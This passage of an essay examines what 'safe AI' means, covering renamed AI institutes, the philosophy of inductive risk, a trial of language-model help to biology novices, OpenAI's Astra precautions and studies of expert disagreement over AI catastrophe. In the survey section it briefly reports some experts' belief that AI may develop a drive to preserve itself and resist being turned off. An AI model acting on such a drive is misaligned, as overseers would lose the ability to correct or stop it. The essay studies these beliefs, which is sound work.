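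Soares wasn't recommending that anyone settle for these odds. He thought humanity was on course to build an AGI that would almost certainly kill everyone, and that most of the difficulty was in improving on that at all. Anyone who could get the risk down to 50% with an AGI powerful enough to end the danger from other AI projects could probably reduce it much further. His definition therefore describes a milestone for researchers, and it would be alarming if a company used it as the standard for calling a product safe to release.

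One reader replied that safety is "an ongoing process that prevents bad outcomes", not a single system that doesn't destroy the world, which is close to the system-safety view. Soares didn't much like the word "safety" because he feared it would encourage people to aim for a harmless but useless machine, or to refuse every risk even when the benefits were clearly greater.

### Two institutes change their names

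The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Nelson complained that the institute had a narrow, technical conception of safety, focused on advanced future systems. But Fearnley and Habli quote the institute's own account of "safety-relevant properties", which included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy. Both descriptions can be right, because the institute restricted which systems it studied more than which harms it looked for.

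On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, the government also said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

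Yet TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* quotes Kyle saying the institute's work "won't change". That could be true of bias if the institute had never done much about it, whatever was on its published list. But some things did change. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team to study criminal misuse. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* cited a partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI.

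In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. Albergotti had reported in 2024 that the institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance had said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

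People who want a narrow definition can say they saw this coming. Someone at a White House advisory committee meeting had told Albergotti of a worry that "AI safety" would become synonymous with what conservatives call "woke AI". Khlaaf and Myers West blame the other side. They think talk of alignment and speculative capabilities had separated "safety" from ordinary engineering, which let Vance dismiss safety and call for "reliable power plants" in the same speech, although power plants are reliable partly because of safety engineering.

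The renamings don't show which explanation is right. The two governments kept the work on weapons and cyber-attacks, as people with a narrow definition would wish, but dropped the word "safety", which those people wanted to protect. Both countries had also changed governments since the institutes opened, so new priorities probably led to the new names rather than the reverse. Still, both governments evidently thought the word affected how companies and voters understood the institutes' purpose.

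### Is "safe AI" essentially contested?

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that people will never stop disputing the proper use of some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, and that these disputes are reasonable. He set seven conditions for calling a concept "essentially contested", but people now often use the term for any concept they argue about a lot.

| Gallie's condition | Does "safe AI" meet it? |
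|---|---|
| The concept credits something with value | Yes, since people normally use "safe" to recommend |
| The valued thing is complex | Yes, since it involves many harms and settings |
| People can reasonably weigh its parts differently | Yes, since some put extinction first and others injustice |
| It is open to revision as circumstances change | Yes, since chatbots raised new worries about dependence |
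| Each side knows that others contest its use, and sees something of their reasons | Partly |
| All sides look back to an original example whose authority they accept | Doubtful |
| Their rivalry plausibly helps to sustain or improve on that example | Doubtful |

Yudkowsky and Nelson know that other people use "safety" differently. But Khlaaf and Myers West treat rival uses as mistakes about an established technical term. And if Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right, many researchers haven't noticed that the concept of safety they say they hold differs from the one they use in their work.

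The original example is harder to find. Kroll and colleagues would point to aviation and nuclear power, where people have learned from decades of accidents. People who worry about extinction often reply that an accident that caused it would leave nobody to learn from it. On the last condition, the rivalry has pushed some developers to say more clearly which harms they mean, but it has also split the field into factions.

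Gallie included the last two conditions to distinguish a single contested concept from several concepts that people confuse because they share a name. If "safe AI" doesn't meet them, Yudkowsky's advice to use separate names looks good. One report could cover how likely a system is to help someone make a weapon, and another how often it treats loan applicants unfairly. If "safe AI" does meet them, perhaps because everyone is thinking of something like an aeroplane that passengers can board without inspecting, no definition will end the argument.

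Separate names would help most with disputes about harms and settings, because people can list those side by side. They would help much less with disputes about the threshold. Soares and Starr both counted deaths, but anyone comparing their limits will still have to decide how many deaths are too many.

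## Can the evidence for safety be weighed without value judgements?

Assessors A and C gave different verdicts on the medical chatbot because they applied different standards of proof. Philosophers of science have debated since the mid-twentieth century whether anyone can set such a standard without judging what would be good or bad.

### Drugs and belt buckles

Richard Rudner made the classic case in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Others had already pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study and have human biases. Rudner thought these arguments were weak, because a defender of value-free science can reply that choosing a problem comes before the science starts, and that good scientists try to keep their biases out of it. He wanted to find value judgements in something scientists can't avoid doing.

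Rudner argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Since no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient, but less sure before accepting that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

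Carl Hempel later called the chance of such a mistake "inductive risk". Douglas (2000) explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that Hempel also insisted value judgements can neither support a hypothesis nor count against it. For example, the fact that a drug would kill people if it were contaminated is only a reason to demand more evidence that it is safe, and doesn't make contamination any more likely.

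It is wishful thinking for a company to become more confident in its chatbot because a delay would be expensive. If the expense instead leads the company to demand less evidence, the company is reasoning as Rudner described, although it may be weighing the wrong consequences.

### How sure is sure enough?

A little algebra makes Rudner's point exact. It starts from what Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls the Bayes criterion. Under this rule, people should choose the action with the highest expected value, counting both benefits and harms.

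Let p be the probability that a system is unsafe, meaning that its risk is above the agreed threshold. Let h be the cost of releasing an unsafe system and w the cost of withholding a safe one, and suppose that the two correct decisions cost nothing. Releasing the system then has an expected cost of p × h, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × w. Releasing is better if p × h is less than (1 − p) × w. Adding p × w to both sides gives p × (w + h) < w, so the rule is:

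**Treat the system as safe only if p < w / (w + h).**

Suppose two assessors both think a system has a 5% probability of being unsafe. One thinks releasing an unsafe system would be 9 times as bad as withholding a safe one, and the other thinks it would be 99 times as bad.

| w : h | Highest acceptable p | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of withholding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
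| 1 : 9 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.95 | Release |
| 1 : 99 | 1% | 4.95 | 0.95 | Withhold |

Two people can have the same beliefs about an AI system and reach opposite decisions about whether it is safe, because one accepts a probability of harm of up to 1% and the other accepts up to 10%. They would agree if new evidence pushed the probability below 1% or above 10%.

It therefore helps to ask people who disagree about a release how likely they think the system is to be unsafe. If their answers differ, they have an empirical disagreement, but if their answers match, they probably disagree about how bad each kind of mistake would be. That disagreement can also be empirical, because h depends on facts such as how many people will use the system and whether the company could withdraw it in time. Only the question of how to weigh injuries against lost benefits is purely normative.

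The limit on risk also depends on whose losses the rule counts. A company that loses sales by waiting but doesn't pay for every injury will set a higher limit than its customers would.

The rule leaves out the option of testing further. In the example, a test that settled the question would be worth up to 0.45w to the first assessor and up to 0.95w to the second. If the burden of running the test were less than 0.45w, both should want to run it before deciding, even though they disagree about what to do without it.

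Assessor C wanted a 95% bound before calling the medical chatbot safe. If he takes this to mean allowing a 5% probability of error, which isn't quite what a confidence bound means, he is treating the release of an unsafe chatbot as 19 times as bad as withholding a safe one, though he may never have thought about that number. According to a statistics textbook that Rudner quotes, there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels, such as 5% and 1%, which became established without a rigid theoretical justification.

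The rule also determines who should bear the burden of proof, meaning which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. When h is larger than w, the limit is below 50%, so a system should sometimes be withheld even if it is probably safe. The burden then falls on those who say it is safe. For a treatment that is a dying patient's only hope, w may be larger than h, and the burden then falls on those who would withhold it.

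### Counting tumours

Rudner's argument was about the moment when a scientist accepts a hypothesis. Heather Douglas argued that scientists run the same kind of risk earlier, when they choose a method, describe the data and interpret the results. Her examples come from experiments on whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in rats.

Researchers first have to choose a significance level, which determines how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats has to be before they attribute it to the dose. If they set a strict level, they will miss more real effects, and regulators may protect the public too little. If they set a loose one, they will report more effects that aren't real, and industry may pay for unnecessary regulations. They can reduce both kinds of error by using more rats, but a two-year study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million.

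A pathologist who classes every borderline growth in a rat's liver as harmless will make dioxins look safer than one who classes them all as cancer. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study that became central to the regulation of dioxins. Pathologists have examined its slides of female rats' livers at least three times, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The third time, in 1990, seven experts re-examining the slides at the paper industry's request couldn't agree, so they decided by majority vote. Their count led Maine to relax its rules.

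Douglas supports blinding, which here would mean hiding from the pathologists which dose each rat received. That remedy couldn't fully work, because the two higher doses visibly damaged the liver in other ways, and most of the borderline growths were in those rats.

Finally, the scientists have to decide what the results mean. At the lowest dose, the rats didn't develop significantly more cancer than undosed rats. This might mean that small doses are harmless, or that 50 female rats at each dose were too few to reveal the harm. If the lowest dose caused one extra cancer per hundred rats, a group of 50 would have only half an extra case on average, which is too small a difference to notice. Countries that assumed a harmless dose exists set their limits about 100 times higher than countries that didn't.

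Douglas doesn't think values matter everywhere in science. Nobody needs to consider the consequences of a mistake that has almost no chance of happening, and a mistake about the physics of atom beams is unlikely to hurt anyone. Neither exception covers much safety testing. Chatbot testers also have to classify borderline cases, and their mistakes can affect patients.

### Children and monkeys

Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. He concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses, and should instead report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do.

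Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence may be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. Whether the laboratory declares the batch free of live virus or declines to, its decision will be wrong for one of them. Always applying the strictest standard wouldn't help, because that standard would be wrong for the monkeys. But if the laboratory reports the probability that the batch is free of live virus, the doctor and the vet can each weigh how much harm a mistake would do.

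Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey answered that a scientist's job is not to accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities. This answer is a little hasty, since the laboratory has to publish some number. Jeffrey admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of probability and that it didn't look much like real science. Textbooks on electricity present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

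Douglas has a more practical objection. People treat what scientists say as authoritative, so scientists are responsible for the foreseeable results of their mistakes. And before the laboratory gives the doctor a probability, it makes choices such as how to treat a doubtful sample. The doctor knows nothing about these choices, so he can apply his own standard only to the final number.

Jeffrey's division of work is useful for safety claims, but it doesn't remove the value judgement. Someone still has to weigh w against h to turn "The probability that this chatbot is unsafe is 5%" into a verdict. In AI, the company that estimates the probability often also decides whether to release the system. If it published the estimate, a hospital with different stakes could at least reach its own conclusion.

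### Saying less

Often nobody can give a believable probability. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that scientists can still avoid value judgements by saying only what they are sure of. They can give a range, say that something is possible, or state what follows from assuming a particular model or significance level. In the dioxin case, they could report the results both with and without the assumption that some dose is harmless. If they can't be sure of even that much, they can say that they don't know.

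Betz's main example is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors. It describes six states of knowledge, from processes that scientists barely understand to quantities for which they can work out a full probability distribution, and recommends a suitable kind of statement for each. He wants scientists to keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as "coal burns" or "plutonium is toxic", which politicians can take for granted. His reason is that if scientists' findings contain their moral views, a handful of experts will set goals that voters and their representatives should set.

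In a 2009 book, Douglas argued that hedging doesn't remove the need for values. A scientist who reports an uncertainty still has to decide that her estimate of it is accurate enough, and deciding that some remaining doubt is unimportant is a moral judgement. Betz quotes this passage and replies that it is true of only some hedged claims. A claim such as "We have not been able to refute this" can be as certain as anything else people rely on. It could still be wrong, but so could what everyone believes about coal, and no sensible politician worries about that possibility.

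Betz is probably right that scientists can always find something safe to say, but the safest statements are often the least useful. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, and the choice between saying more and being surer looks like one of these trade-offs. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks that advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. Suppose a minister wants every danger labelled low, medium or high. An adviser whose evidence falls near a boundary has to choose a label, and she ought to consider which mistake would be worse.

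A more modest position is that scientists should minimise the influence of such values when they accept or reject claims, without expecting to eliminate it. *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’* (Stamenkovic, 2023) defends a version of this. The position suits safety testing well, because testers can publish ranges and borderline cases even though somebody must eventually make a yes-or-no decision.

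### 153 novices in a laboratory

Some people worry that language models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether such models help novices with this kind of laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

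Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This was the main outcome. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut people's chances of success to about a quarter or more than doubled them.

One reader may conclude that the trial showed no uplift, meaning no extra ability to do the work, and another that it didn't rule out uplift. Both are right, but they disagree about the burden of proof. The first wants evidence that the models help before worrying about them, while the second wants evidence that the models don't help before relaxing.

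The trial was also too small to settle the matter. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the language-model group would succeed. Far fewer people did, and the researchers later calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned. They estimated that language models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of at least some benefit at about 85%. People with language models also got further through the procedures, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

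Applying the decision rule to this estimate requires some extra assumptions. Suppose a regulator would call a model unsafe if it more than doubled a novice's chance of success at such a task. Hong and colleagues don't give the probability that the model does this, but their interval implies roughly 13% if the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Someone who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 4 times as bad as withholding a safe one would accept a probability of up to 20% and release the model, while someone who thinks it is 9 times as bad would accept only up to 10% and withhold it. If the regulator instead called a model unsafe only when it more than tripled the novice's chance of success, the probability would drop to under 1%, and both people would release the model.

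The trial also contains an example of what Douglas found in the dioxin studies. 69% of people with language models succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55% of those without. That difference falls just short of significance at the 5% level, but it becomes significant if one leaves out the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues report both results, as Betz would recommend, but treat the first as the main one. Someone more worried about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm might have chosen the second.

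None of this settles how much a newer model would help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, since the technology and people's skill with it keep improving. Disagreement about how helpful a newer model would be is empirical, and another trial could help resolve it.

### "Cannot rule out"

AI companies sometimes take precautions before they know whether they need them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model still in development. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide which safeguards its models need, a model has critical capabilities if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. According to Help Net Security's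 *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had not yet classified the model but paused any work on it that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

This reverses the usual burden of proof. OpenAI acted because it lacked evidence that Astra wasn't dangerous, rather than waiting for evidence that it was. The decision rule supports this if taking unnecessary precautions would do much less harm than failing to take necessary ones. If failing to take necessary precautions would be 99 times as bad as taking unnecessary ones, OpenAI should take them whenever the probability of critical capabilities is above 1%.

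Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" is true of nearly everything. A strict version of the idea is the minimax rule, under which people choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Jeffrey thought this was too cautious as a general policy because it treats nature as an intelligent enemy, but he allowed that it might suit some decisions. A company that followed the rule would have locked down much weaker models too. OpenAI said it had reached its conclusion because Astra performed so well in early tests, so it must have had at least a rough level of probability in mind, and choosing that level is a value judgement.

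The phrase also shows how hedging can leave out information that others need. OpenAI could be confident that the statement was true, which is what Betz asks for, but "cannot rule out" fits a probability of 3% as well as one of 60%. An outsider who weighed the consequences differently couldn't use it to decide whether the precautions were strong enough. Jeffrey would have asked OpenAI to state the probability.

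OpenAI then gathered more evidence. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Anyone who had agreed with the precautions in August but doubted that Astra was so capable now had a factual reason to change their mind.

Two days later OpenAI released the model, by then called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as critical in cybersecurity and reports that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful use. Whether Astra was safe to release therefore depended on a further hypothesis, that the protections would work, which the classification did not settle.

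If OpenAI had applied August's standard to that hypothesis, it could hardly have released anything, because nobody can rule out a safeguard failing. OpenAI can reply that, as with the children and the monkeys, different actions call for different standards. Tightening security around an unreleased model costs much less than cancelling a release. But people outside the company would suffer much of the harm if the protections failed, and they may not accept OpenAI's estimate of how w compares with h.

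## What do experts who disagree about AI risk disagree about?

It is harder to say what divides real experts than what divides the four invented assessors of the medical chatbot, because real experts leave many of their reasons unsaid. Two groups of researchers have studied why people disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. One analysed eight years of podcast interviews, and the other had 22 people argue with each other for eight weeks. Both found that the disagreement is mainly about causes and forecasts, which would make it mostly empirical. Older research on climate change and nuclear waste is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion, because it suggests that people's values affect which facts they accept.

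### Sorting the arguments on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) collected what guests said about AI on nearly every episode of Lex Fridman's podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Fridman is a computer scientist whose interviews often last two or three hours. Two language models separately summarised each guest's views on the risks and effects of AI, and a third compared the summaries with the transcript and wrote a final version. The models used the same process to extract each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises that the argument needed.

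The models sorted the premises into five types. Factual premises describe how things are or were, forecasts describe how they will be, and causal premises describe what leads to what. Definitional premises specify what a word covers, and evaluative premises describe something as good or bad. Disagreements about definitional premises are conceptual, those about evaluative premises are normative, and the rest are empirical.

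This produced 1,943 conclusions. Koçak and colleagues studied three topics in detail: existential risk, jobs, and human relationships, including those with AI companions. For each topic, they paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, then used the models to check whether one person could consistently hold both and, if not, to find the premises that clashed. A clash counted as a root disagreement if it didn't depend on any other clash.

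One pair is the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who thinks catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent machine forever. The models found three root disagreements. LeCun forecasts that AI will improve gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards along the way, while Yampolskiy forecasts that it will keep modifying itself beyond anyone's control. LeCun also thinks well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones, while Yampolskiy thinks an existential disaster would leave no second chance. Finally, they disagree about whether people's past success in finding countermeasures to earlier technologies is relevant. Neither thinks extinction would be acceptable.

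Guests state many more facts than value judgements, so factual disagreements might be common only because there are more facts to dispute. Koçak and her colleagues therefore calculated how common each type of disagreement would be if people disputed every type of premise equally often. For example, if 40% of the premises in two opposing arguments are factual, the baseline for factual disagreements is also 40%. The table gives each type's share of root disagreements, with the baseline in brackets.

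| Type | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

About 85% of the root disagreements over existential risk are empirical (the sum of the first three rows), compared with 93% for jobs and 60% for relationships. The speakers mostly disagree about what current and past facts will lead to, and they dispute the facts themselves much less often than the baseline predicts.

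In the debate about relationships with AI, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, argues that chatbots can make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her measurements, but he doubts that comfort from a machine has the value of human company. Evaluative disagreements were about 4 percentage points above the baseline for this topic, and definitional disagreements were about 6 points above it. However, the sample was small, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

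Optimists and pessimists about AI companions were often talking about different things. Only about a quarter of the opposing pairs on relationships contradicted each other, compared with 82% on existential risk.

### What the sorting could miss

Two doctoral students checked the arguments that the models had extracted from 30 of the summaries. They accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found no fabrications. But they didn't check the later step, in which the models identified which premises conflicted and classified each conflict. The only evidence about that step is how often the models agreed with each other, and two models can agree and both be wrong. On existential risk, the first two models both found about 74% of the conflicts, and they gave those conflicts the same type about 85% of the time.

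Speakers left 42.5% of evaluative premises unstated, compared with about 9% of factual premises and 5% of forecasts. Koçak and colleagues reply that they didn't mistake silence for agreement, because the models filled these gaps. This only partly answers the concern. If a guest warns that AI could kill everyone, a model can easily supply the premise that this would be bad. It has much less evidence for inferring his view if he privately thinks that a 1% chance of extinction is worth accepting to cure most diseases.

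The choice of topic also affects the result. Nearly everyone thinks human extinction would be terrible, so people who argue about existential risk already agree on one of the main normative questions, whether the harm counts. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how likely extinction is.

The five types also don't include a separate category for the standard of proof. Yampolskiy concludes in part that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, and LeCun concludes in part that the risks are manageable. Someone could accept both claims, since nobody can guarantee that an airliner will never crash either. If Yampolskiy wants a guarantee and LeCun would settle for manageable risks, they disagree about how much safety is enough, even though all three of their root disagreements count as empirical.

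Koçak and her colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good grounds for believing or doing something. In a few cases, the models created a new label for a dispute of the second kind, such as whether estimates of a risk justify action, and the researchers reclassified it as evaluative. These cases are too rare to affect the totals, but the models may have put many similar disputes under one of the five types without anyone noticing.

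Finally, one host chose all the guests. Guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic, so a podcast with a different mix of guests might produce different results. The study also covers only the reasons people gave in public, and the researchers make no claim about why anyone really holds their view.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other people in the effective altruism movement. The eleven sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and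 the median concerned participant 31. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's small move wasn't all due to the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

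One group thought the catastrophe more than 160 times as likely as the other did. The groups understood each other's arguments and could summarise them well. They were also answering a precisely defined question, so the dispute wasn't about the meaning of "catastrophe".

The concerned participants and the sceptics both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

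The gap nearly closed when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a large fall in population or human wellbeing. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one of these, and the sceptics gave 30%. This question changed both the period and the list of harms, so it is hard to know which brought the groups together. The longer period probably mattered more than counting disasters that leave survivors, because the groups were still far apart on the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100. The concerned group's median estimate was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%.

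Some of the disagreement wasn't specifically about AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* adds that the sceptics thought the world more resilient to catastrophes.

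People disagree about how strongly a long theoretical argument supports a forecast. This is neither a question about AI nor a moral one. It is closer to a disagreement about the standard of proof, except that the standard of proof concerns how sure people need to be before acting.

The collaboration supports the claim that these disagreements aren't mainly moral conflicts less strongly than Koçak and colleagues suggest. They cite it as independent evidence because unstated values had months to come out. But the participants were trying to explain a difference between two probabilities, so they naturally talked about what would make a catastrophe more or less likely. They would have had more reason to bring up their values if the main question had been how much risk people should accept.

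### Does the probability change the policy?

One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute study said governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Another said the sceptics regarded a 1% risk as high.

If the highest acceptable risk is below 1%, both estimates lead to the same verdict. For someone who accepts such a limit, months of argument about the probability wouldn't change whether governments should act.

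It could still change how much they should do. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of losing 60% of them means 48 million expected deaths, and a 25% chance means 1.2 billion. A policy that halved the risk would prevent 24 million expected deaths in the first case and 600 million in the second. It might be reasonable to give up far more for the policy in the second case, for example by delaying useful medicines for years. So the sceptic is right that both estimates justify action, but they may not justify the same action.

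Conversely, people can agree on the probability and still disagree about whether to go ahead, like the two assessors who both gave a system a 5% chance of being unsafe. A study that recorded only their probabilities would miss this disagreement.

### Beliefs and wishes in surveys

No recent survey of AI experts cleanly separates facts from values. The closest is Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning about both. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least one in five agreed with both statements. Like the sceptics in the collaboration, these people apparently thought a risk could be exaggerated and still deserve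 attention.

Field found that respondents' beliefs formed clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that people could always turn it off and that future systems wouldn't have goals of their own. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. These beliefs were related to when, if ever, respondents wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be built. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

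The correlation between wanting AGI soon and believing it could be turned off doesn't show which came first. The obvious explanation is that people want AGI soon because they think they could turn it off, but some may think they could turn it off because they want it soon. Some of the statements also mix facts and values. For example, someone who rejects "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" may think that AGI is close, or that it is distant but still worth worrying about. Only 10% of the people Field emailed replied, about ten of them safety researchers, so the percentages may not represent experts in general.

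In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Noetel (2026) reports a larger study of 272 experts, but it concerns priorities, which depend on both how likely a harm is and how much it matters.

Even disputes about priorities can depend on facts. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future "AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. Critics of such talk often make the causal claim that it distracts from immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. They showed participants headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, and found no sign of such distraction. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. This counts against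 the claim for newspaper readers, but governments and research funders might still be distracted.

### Do values decide which facts people accept?

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, would doubt that more research can settle this kind of dispute. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), he argued that science offers so many facts that each side in a political controversy can find legitimate ones to support its position. Different disciplines study different parts of a problem, and each may fit some values better than others. Each side can therefore accept the other's facts but think its own are the ones that matter. On this view, what people call scientific uncertainty is often a lack of fit between bodies of good research, and political conflict makes that lack of fit worse.

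One of Sarewitz's examples was the 2000 US presidential election. How many people in Florida had voted for each candidate was a factual question, but legal and political processes ended the dispute, rather than a more accurate count. He concluded that people should bring the values behind environmental controversies into the open and settle them politically before expecting much help from science.

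Many of the findings from the two AI studies are compatible with this. The podcast guests rarely disputed each other's facts, but used them to support opposite conclusions. In the collaboration, one group started from the extinction of less intelligent species and the other from the slow pace of most historical change. Both starting points are well supported, and no experiment shows which is the better guide to AI.

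But Sarewitz's argument also needs a link between the facts people choose and what they value, and neither study tested for one. The sceptics and the concerned participants both thought extinction would be terrible. They may have chosen different comparisons because of their training, since superforecasters learn to start from how often similar things have happened. Sarewitz's argument would gain support if people who care most about technological progress, or who most distrust governments, found the sceptics' comparison more convincing whatever their profession.

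Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology, did look for a link of this kind in disputes about other risks. He and his colleagues grouped people by their views on how society should work, including how equal it should be and how much it should leave to individuals. According to his theory of cultural cognition, people tend to accept the claims about risk that fit the outlook of the groups they belong to. In a study of about 1,500 American adults published in 2012, those who knew more science and were better with numbers were more divided along cultural lines over climate change than people who knew less, but they were not more worried about it overall.

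Kahan explained the pattern by proposing that people use their skills to defend their group's position. One person's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate, but she can lose her friends' respect if she holds the wrong one. Others reply that people with different outlooks also trust different sources. Two people who reason honestly from their own sources may therefore reach very different conclusions, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone was defending their group's position.

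If disagreement about AI risk is like disagreement about climate change, education won't bring the sides together. Field found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with AI safety concepts, and suggested that better explanations would help. But people may learn those concepts because they are already worried. The sceptics in the collaboration read the main arguments and could repeat them accurately, but hardly changed their views.

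The Forecasting Research Institute also found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Kahan might attribute this to group loyalty. The institute thinks it more likely that participants trusted their peers' reasoning and would assume that new evidence had persuaded them, but it couldn't tell the two explanations apart.

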